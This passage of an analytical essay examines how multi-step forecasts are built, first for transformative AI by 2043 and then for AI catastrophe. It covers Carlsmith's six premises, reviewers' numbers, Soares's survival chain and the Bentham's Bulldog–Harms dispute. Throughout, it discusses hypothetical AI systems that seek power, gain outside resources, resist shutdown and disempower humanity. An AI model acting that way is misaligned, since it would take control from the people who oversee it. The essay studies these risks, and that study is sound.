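It is unclear whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made this error. They clearly adjusted some figures, such as the one for chips and power, while others stay close to ordinary trends. Their hardware forecast roughly continues the recent rate of improvement, and their risk of a depression is simply the historical rate, even though an economy on the verge of automating all work would hardly be typical. But people who sincerely believe that early AI will not speed things up much would also give low conditional figures.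 If that is what they believe, their arithmetic is sound, and critics have to dispute the belief.

A shared cause can't explain the whole gap between the paper's estimate and the judges'. The probability of completing all five steps can't exceed that of the running-cost step alone, which is 16%. Accounting for the disruptions lowers that maximum to 6%, however strongly the steps depend on one another. To reach 10%, a critic has to change the probabilities of individual steps or remove some of them.

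### A procedure for weighing a forecast

The same checks apply to any forecast built from steps or routes:

1. Fix the outcome and the deadline so precisely that two people would later agree on whether it had happened.
2. Test whether each step is required by trying to describe a world that reaches the outcome without it.
3. List the routes within each step, and keep only those that could work in time.
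4. Name the causes that several steps or routes share.
5. Assign conditional probabilities, with separate figures for worlds in which the main shared cause is present and absent.
6. Break down the opposite outcome too, and estimate its parts afresh.
7. Compare both results with a single forecast of the whole, written down before doing any arithmetic.
8. Find the observation that would move the estimate most.

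The first check reveals an ambiguity in the 2043 forecast. The contest question was about what AI *could* do, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required AI to be in wide use and based their chip estimate on AI doing 10% of all paid work. The example below uses their stricter reading and a deadline of 1 January 2043 so that the results are comparable.

AI doesn't strictly need to learn faster than people, because with good algorithms by 2030 it would have twelve years to train. The first two steps therefore make more sense as a single question of whether AI will be able to learn nearly all jobs in time. This definition still requires robots, since so much of the world's work is physical. Several kinds of robot might work, and either cheaper chips or more efficient models could lower running costs. Human-operated robots don't provide another route, because a person would still be doing the job.

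The main shared cause is again whether AI speeds up its own development. The probabilities here are guesses chosen to show the method. They need not match the published averages, so the chance of a speed-up can be higher than before.

| Step, assuming the ones above it | AI speeds up its own development (60%) | It does not (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI can learn nearly all jobs | 80% | 30% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour | 90% | 70% |
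| There are enough robots, chips and power | 50% | 25% |
| No disruption delays it past the deadline | 60% | 60% |
| All four | 22% | 3% |

Weighting the two columns gives a total of 14%.

A forecaster can check the 14% forecast by adding up the ways AI could miss the date. In this example, the first thing to go wrong is AI's ability in 40% of cases, its running cost in 8.4%, a shortage of robots, chips or power in 27.9%, and a disruption in 9.5%. These add up to the remaining 86% because they come from the same table as the forecast. The check becomes useful when the forecaster estimates each reason from scratch. If the forecaster now sees a 30% chance, rather than 40%, that AI will still be unable to learn most jobs in 2043, and the other figures stay the same, the forecast rises to 24%. The forecaster then has to decide whether to believe 14% or 24%.

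Counting possible futures doesn't show how likely each one is. In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe 20 futures without transformative AI and two with it, and say that weighting them equally would give a 9% chance of transformative AI. They admit that someone who listed two failures and 20 successes could argue for 91% in the same way. Yet they still treat the greater number of paths to failure as a reason for a low forecast, when a longer list of failures may only mean that the writer spent more time imagining failure.

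The judges' range of 10–45% can serve as the undecomposed forecast, although it dates from 2023 and a fresh one would be better. Both 14% and 24% fall inside it, but this is weak support because the range is wide and anyone who knows it can adjust ten guesses until the product fits. The paper's 0.4% is far outside it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were surprised by how low that figure was, but kept it because they trusted the parts more than their intuition about the whole. A forecaster who finds a gap that large should recheck the inputs, starting with the 16% for running cost.

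The most informative observation depends on which numbers one accepts. In the published chain, it would be proof that AI able to do most jobs is cheap to run, which would raise the total from 0.4% to about 2.5%. In the example, certainty that there will be enough robots, chips and power would raise the forecast from 14% to 31%, more than certainty about any other step. An early sign would be a robot that learns an unfamiliar manual job within weeks, followed by orders for millions of them. In the online discussion, one author proposed a similar test, saying that if self-driving cars can quickly learn to drive in countries with different signs and rules by 2030, that would be a strong reason to expect transformative AI sooner.

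## Estimates of AI catastrophe built from steps and routes

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe range from a tiny fraction of 1% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from real disagreement about AI, but some comes from what forecasters choose to list. A forecaster who lists everything that has to go wrong and multiplies the probabilities gets a low probability of disaster. The same method gives a low probability of survival when the list is of everything that has to go right.

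### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known chain estimate of this kind. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems are labeled "advanced agents" in the table. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

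| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, advanced agents are possible and affordable to build | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised tools that don't plan might do most of the work |
| Agents that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | Testing might reveal most of the problems before release |
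| Some of these agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures might already have prompted a response |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | People might regain control even after damage on that scale |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future anyway |

The six figures multiply to about 5%. In 2021 Carlsmith thought this slightly too low, because AI could cause such a catastrophe without all six premises being true. For example, researchers might build advanced agents out of curiosity, or less capable systems might seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for these cases. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

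When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Any product of six probabilities is this sensitive to its inputs. Six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, and six at 86% each multiply to about 40%.

Carlsmith knew of the errors Yudkowsky describes as the multiple-stage fallacy, so he added an appendix that restates the argument with three premises: advanced agents become possible (65%), dangerous ones are much easier to build than safe ones (35%), and they disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is again about 5%. That agreement is weak evidence, because he deliberately made his numbers consistent.

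The two estimates aren't perfectly consistent, either. The short version drops the premise about incentives, so it covers every catastrophe in the long version and a few others. Its probability should therefore be at least as high, but the exact products are 4.6% for three premises and 5.1% for six. This difference is trivial, but it shows that someone who knows what total to aim for can still miss it slightly when estimating larger pieces of the argument.

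Carlsmith warns that compressing an argument into fewer premises can hide how many things it requires. The 20% in the short version covers three separate premises of the long one. A forecaster who commented on the draft gave a similar warning about arguments that describe several routes to an outcome. If none of the routes seems too improbable, people may be too quick to conclude that the outcome must be very likely.

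### What the reviewers' numbers have in common

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, which Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The philosopher David Thorstad estimated about 0.00002%. Others were far more pessimistic. Lifland (2022), in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the six premises 65, 90, 75, 90, 80 and 95%, which multiply to 30%. Each figure is at most double Carlsmith's for the same premise, but the product is almost six times as high as his.

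Two reviewers doubted the probabilities they got by multiplying their own estimates. Ben Garfinkel's answers multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed a couple of per cent. He thought the number of premises might have biased the result downwards, even if the argument does require them all. Daniel Kokotajlo was also more pessimistic than the product of his six numbers, and gave the multiple-stage fallacy as a reason. Neither case shows that the direct guess was more accurate than the product.

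Reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. One reader of the reviews calculated the correlation between the answers to each pair of premises and found that 13 of the 15 were positive. If each correlation were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

The same reader put almost no trust in that 0.4%. The 15 correlations come from the same six sets of answers, so they are not independent, and a result that chance would rarely produce can still be due to chance. The reader also wondered whether the calculation would have appeared if it had given the opposite result. For the calculation, the reader left out one anonymous reviewer and divided Soares's combined figures evenly among the premises they covered. The even split may have strengthened the correlations, since it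 gave Soares, who was very pessimistic, high figures for all of those premises.

If the pattern is real, a few general beliefs probably explain it. Someone who expects sudden jumps in AI's abilities will think that alignment is hard and that a serious failure could quickly become a total one. Someone who thinks companies usually put profit ahead of caution will expect them to build advanced agents and release them too early. People find it hard to revise these beliefs while imagining that one premise has come true.

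But a correlation across reviewers doesn't show that any reviewer made a mistake, because a consistent pessimist and a consistent optimist would produce the same pattern even if both had conditioned perfectly. The correlation does matter when combining their forecasts. The average of Carlsmith's 5% and Lifland's 30% is about 18%, but averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying gives only 14%. The second method gives a lower number because it mixes one person's optimism about some premises with the other's pessimism about the rest.

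### Soares makes survival the chain

Soares, one of the reviewers, objected to the direction of the calculation. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI above 90% within our lifetimes. People had told him that this seemed to require an improbable series of disasters. He answered that survival requires an improbable series of successes, and that failure at any point leads to ruin.

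His list has about fifteen conditions in three groups:

- *The state of the world.* There must be some way to use AI that prevents disaster, a leading organisation must accept it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way.
- *Technical work.* Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough, work on it productively, and make much of their progress before they have an advanced system to study.
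- *The organisations that build AI.* Their leaders must care about alignment and be able to tell real solutions from false ones under pressure. Their staff must recognise danger signs, and they must not split up or leak the technology.

Soares calls this a toy model and admits that some conditions can substitute for others, so not all of them are strictly required. For instance, an excellent technical solution might make good management less important.

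Soares also raises the objection that he seems to be committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, after warning others about it, by multiplying the chances of many things going right as if they were independent. He agrees that they are correlated, mainly through how competent humanity is, because if people can solve one of these problems, they can probably solve others. He writes that however many problems he lists, his probability of survival can't fall below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

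Invented numbers can show how much correlation between conditions changes an estimate. Suppose survival requires 15 conditions, each with a 73% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all 15 is 0.9%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity handles AI competently, in which case each condition has a 98% chance, and that otherwise each has a 70% chance. The average for each condition is still about 73%, but the chance of survival is 7.8%, nearly all of it from the cases where humanity is competent. Doubling the list to 30 conditions would cut the chance of survival to less than 0.01% if they are independent, but only to 5.5% if they are correlated in this way.

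The floor that Soares describes is therefore real, but it equals the chance of competence only if competent people solve every problem on the list. It also means that most of the list matters little to the estimate. When a single shared cause almost entirely determines whether the problems get solved, an estimate of catastrophe above 90% is mainly a claim that humanity has less than a 10% chance of handling AI well.

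He bases that claim partly on the American government's response to COVID-19, in which he says it blocked private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He also thinks most alignment research doesn't even try to address the lethal problems. On the other side, Carlsmith notes that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have largely refrained from human cloning. A few examples can't settle how humanity will treat a new technology with large commercial rewards, but they are the right kind of evidence for this dispute, unlike a sixteenth condition.

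Critics also questioned individual conditions. One thought some were already nearly certain, such as the condition that people who work on alignment have a central role in AI development. Another pointed out that the argument assumes an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. If it would not, failing one of the conditions need not be fatal. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is far from the limit. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about three days of playing against itself. This is a reason to expect AI to surpass people at many tasks, but the premise still needs a probability because it depends on an argument.

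Kaj Sotala's 2018 chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* catalogues different routes by which AI might become dangerously capable, different amounts of power that might be enough for a catastrophe, and scenarios with one AI or many. This variety makes it harder to dismiss the risk by refuting one scenario. A catastrophe still requires an AI to become capable, turn against people and succeed, but there are several routes through each step.

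### One project or all of them

Another proposal reconciles the two pictures by asking how many AI projects the estimate covers. Within any one project, disaster is a chain. The person who proposed this gave four conditions for the first project to build artificial general intelligence:

| Condition, assuming the ones above it | Probability |
|---|---|
| The AI has goals that would lead it to seek control if they were wrong | 35% |
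| Its developers fail to align it | 25% |
| It gains access to resources in the outside world | 75% |
| It is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe | 80% |

These multiply to 5.25%. Much more pessimistic answers of 65, 85, 85 and 95% would still give only 45%. But if many projects follow, a catastrophe in any one of them is enough, so the overall risk is a many-routes calculation. The same person put that overall risk at about 25%.

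If every later project carried the same 5.25% risk independently, the total would be about 28% after six projects and 93% after fifty. The proposal expects many projects but puts the total at 25%, because it assumes that risk would fall as developers learn from experience and get help from AI systems that are already safe. It also assumes that the projects' outcomes are closely connected, since a method that works for one would probably work for others.

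If the risk fell by a fifth with each new project, the total risk across an endless series of projects would be only 23%. If it halved each time, the total would be 10%. The overall estimate therefore depends more on how quickly safety improves than on the 5.25% for the first project. The total would rise if less careful developers joined, which is why the proposal stresses limiting how many people can build such systems.

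The right comparison for Carlsmith's original 5% is the 25%, not the 5.25% for a single project, because his premises cover the combined effects of all advanced agents built before 2070. The 25%, however, has no fixed deadline. Lifland suspects that readers of Carlsmith's premises make a similar mistake without noticing, asking whether one system or group of systems would take over when the question is whether every developer can avoid building one that does.

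### The five routes behind a 2.6% estimate

The two pictures collided again after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. The review lists five things that could prevent this:

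| Route to safety | Chance of working if those above fail | Futures it saves | Futures still at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 63.0% | 27.0% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% | 18.9% | 8.1% |
| AI misbehaves alarmingly and people shut it down in time | 60% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.6% | 2.6% |

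Multiplying the chances that each route fails (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8) gives the 2.6%. In this estimate, the disaster happens only if all five routes fail, so the estimate is equally a many-routes argument that humanity has a 97.4% chance of avoiding the disaster. The same questions apply to these five routes as to routes to any other outcome, including whether each would be enough, whether they are distinct, and what they share.

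Max Harms, an alignment researcher, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the estimate commits all three of Yudkowsky's errors. Bentham's Bulldog had already answered this charge, saying that each probability explicitly assumes the other routes have failed. On this view, Silver's forecast was different because a candidate who had passed the early stages would very probably pass the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that has given no warning might still fail to kill everyone.

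Harms objects that calling a probability "conditional" doesn't make it conditional. His best evidence is that the reasons given for the third route include steering AI with reinforcement learning and training it in many different environments. The third route matters only if the second, ordinary training, has already failed, and ordinary training includes both methods, so they are counted twice. A commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had used "reinforcement learning from human feedback" loosely, to mean current alignment methods in general, and Harms accepted the correction. The broader meaning makes the double counting worse, because the more methods the second route covers, the fewer remain for the third.

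Suppose alignment is easy in 60% of worlds, where ordinary training works 95% of the time and sophisticated methods work 90% of the time. In the other 40% it is hard, and ordinary training works about 33% of the time and sophisticated methods 40%. Each approach then has a 70% chance overall, as in the review. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that sophisticated methods work drops to 45%. Using 45% for the third route raises the risk from 2.6% to 4.8%. Other connections could lower the risk. For example, AI that is hard to align may also misbehave more openly while it is still weak, which would improve the odds of a shutdown.

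The charge that the review leaves out other routes to disaster is partly fair. Harms mentions misuse by people, a single rogue AI among many safe ones, a gradual loss of control through economic competition, and dangers that nobody has thought of. Bentham's Bulldog left misuse out of the 2.6% but covered it separately in the review, giving about 8% to other ways people might use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. The single rogue AI is a more serious omission. In a paraphrase that Bentham's Bulldog approved, the second route succeeds if the "large majority" of powerful AI systems are aligned, which is not enough if one exception could cause a catastrophe. If twenty developers each have an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 36%. Whether one failure would matter depends on how well the aligned systems could defend everyone else.

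In discussing middling probabilities, Harms focuses on the 60% estimate for a shutdown. He breaks it into five requirements: AI must do something frightening, and people must notice, unite to stop it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Bentham's Bulldog had noted that five stages at 80% each give only about a one-in-three chance overall, and Harms applies the same arithmetic to the shutdown estimate. Replacing 60% with 33% would raise the total risk to 4.3%.

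This reply is effective against someone who relies on the same arithmetic, but it has the fault Harms criticises, because the five requirements are strongly connected. An AI attack that killed thousands would be frightening and impossible to miss, which would make united action and a lasting ban more likely. A better objection is that governments might respond to such an attack by taking over the research and racing one another. Bentham's Bulldog cites the retreat from nuclear power after Chernobyl as a precedent for a shutdown, but Harms notes that many countries kept their reactors and some are still building new ones.

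Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning, and if they do build it, it might be safe. This separates two questions that the 2.6% estimate combines. The book's claim is about what happens *if* anyone builds superintelligence, so a ban, which its authors want, would not be evidence against the claim. Removing the "never built" route raises the estimate only from 2.6% to 2.9%, so this is not the main disagreement between the two sides.

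Using both of the lower figures, 45% for sophisticated methods and 33% for a shutdown, gives a risk of about 8%. That is three times the published estimate but still far below the book's confidence. For a 90% chance of disaster once someone builds superintelligence, the other four routes together must have no more than a 10% chance of working. Establishing that requires an argument that ordinary training will almost certainly fail, not just a list of fallacies, because ordinary training alone accounts for 63 of the 97 percentage points of safety.

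### Which outcome is the default?

Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog treat safety as the default outcome if any step toward disaster fails, whereas Soares treats ruin as the default if any step toward survival fails. A forecaster who gave 70% to each of six independent steps would put the risk of disaster at 12% if the steps were all required for disaster, and at 88% if they were all required for survival. With ten steps, the figures would be 3% and 97%, because each additional uncertain step makes the default outcome more likely.

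Harms gives an example in which splitting a forecast into steps makes disaster look likely. Suppose humanity must survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and a forecaster who knows nothing specific about 2093 puts the chance of surviving that year at 99%, which sounds reasonable. Using 99% for every year implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century. But 99% may be far too low for a late year, because people who had lived safely with superintelligence for decades would probably have solved the main problems.

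Possibilities that an estimate leaves out also count toward its default outcome. Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound because it counts any disaster outside his premises as safety. Any way of surviving that Soares left out counts as ruin in his product. He mentions one himself, that scientists might emulate human brains before anyone builds advanced AI.

The choice of default also affects which forecast seems modest. One reader of Carlsmith's draft objected that a 5% estimate means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, although many people regard a low probability of catastrophe as the cautious answer. High and low estimates both require evidence. An argument that starts from stories of either disaster or survival is open to the objection that each story is speculative.

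Lifland argues that forecasters should think about survival the way a board game player thinks about winning, by looking for positions from which victory is fairly secure. They should ask how humanity might reach a position in which nobody is likely to build a dangerous AI, and how probable that is, because avoiding disaster for the moment is not enough if new developers keep arriving.

In a reply published with the review, Carlsmith agreed that such a position matters but thought "win states" were too broad a target. Humanity could miss a good future because people misuse safe AI, a disaster unrelated to AI occurs, or the result is mediocre. If people in 2070 are still containing one AI failure after another, they will have avoided catastrophe by Carlsmith's deadline without reaching Lifland's secure position. The probability of disaster and the probability of a secure, good future therefore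 need not add up to 100%.

Someone could accept both Carlsmith's original 5% for his path to disaster and a 10% chance that everything on Soares's list goes right. The remaining 85% covers futures that fit neither description. The total risk is 5% if all of those futures are safe and 90% if they all end in disaster. They include some in which nobody solves alignment but AI is too limited to take over, and others in which a reckless developer causes a disaster that Carlsmith's premises exclude. A forecaster has to estimate separately how many of these futures end badly, since the lists don't cover them.
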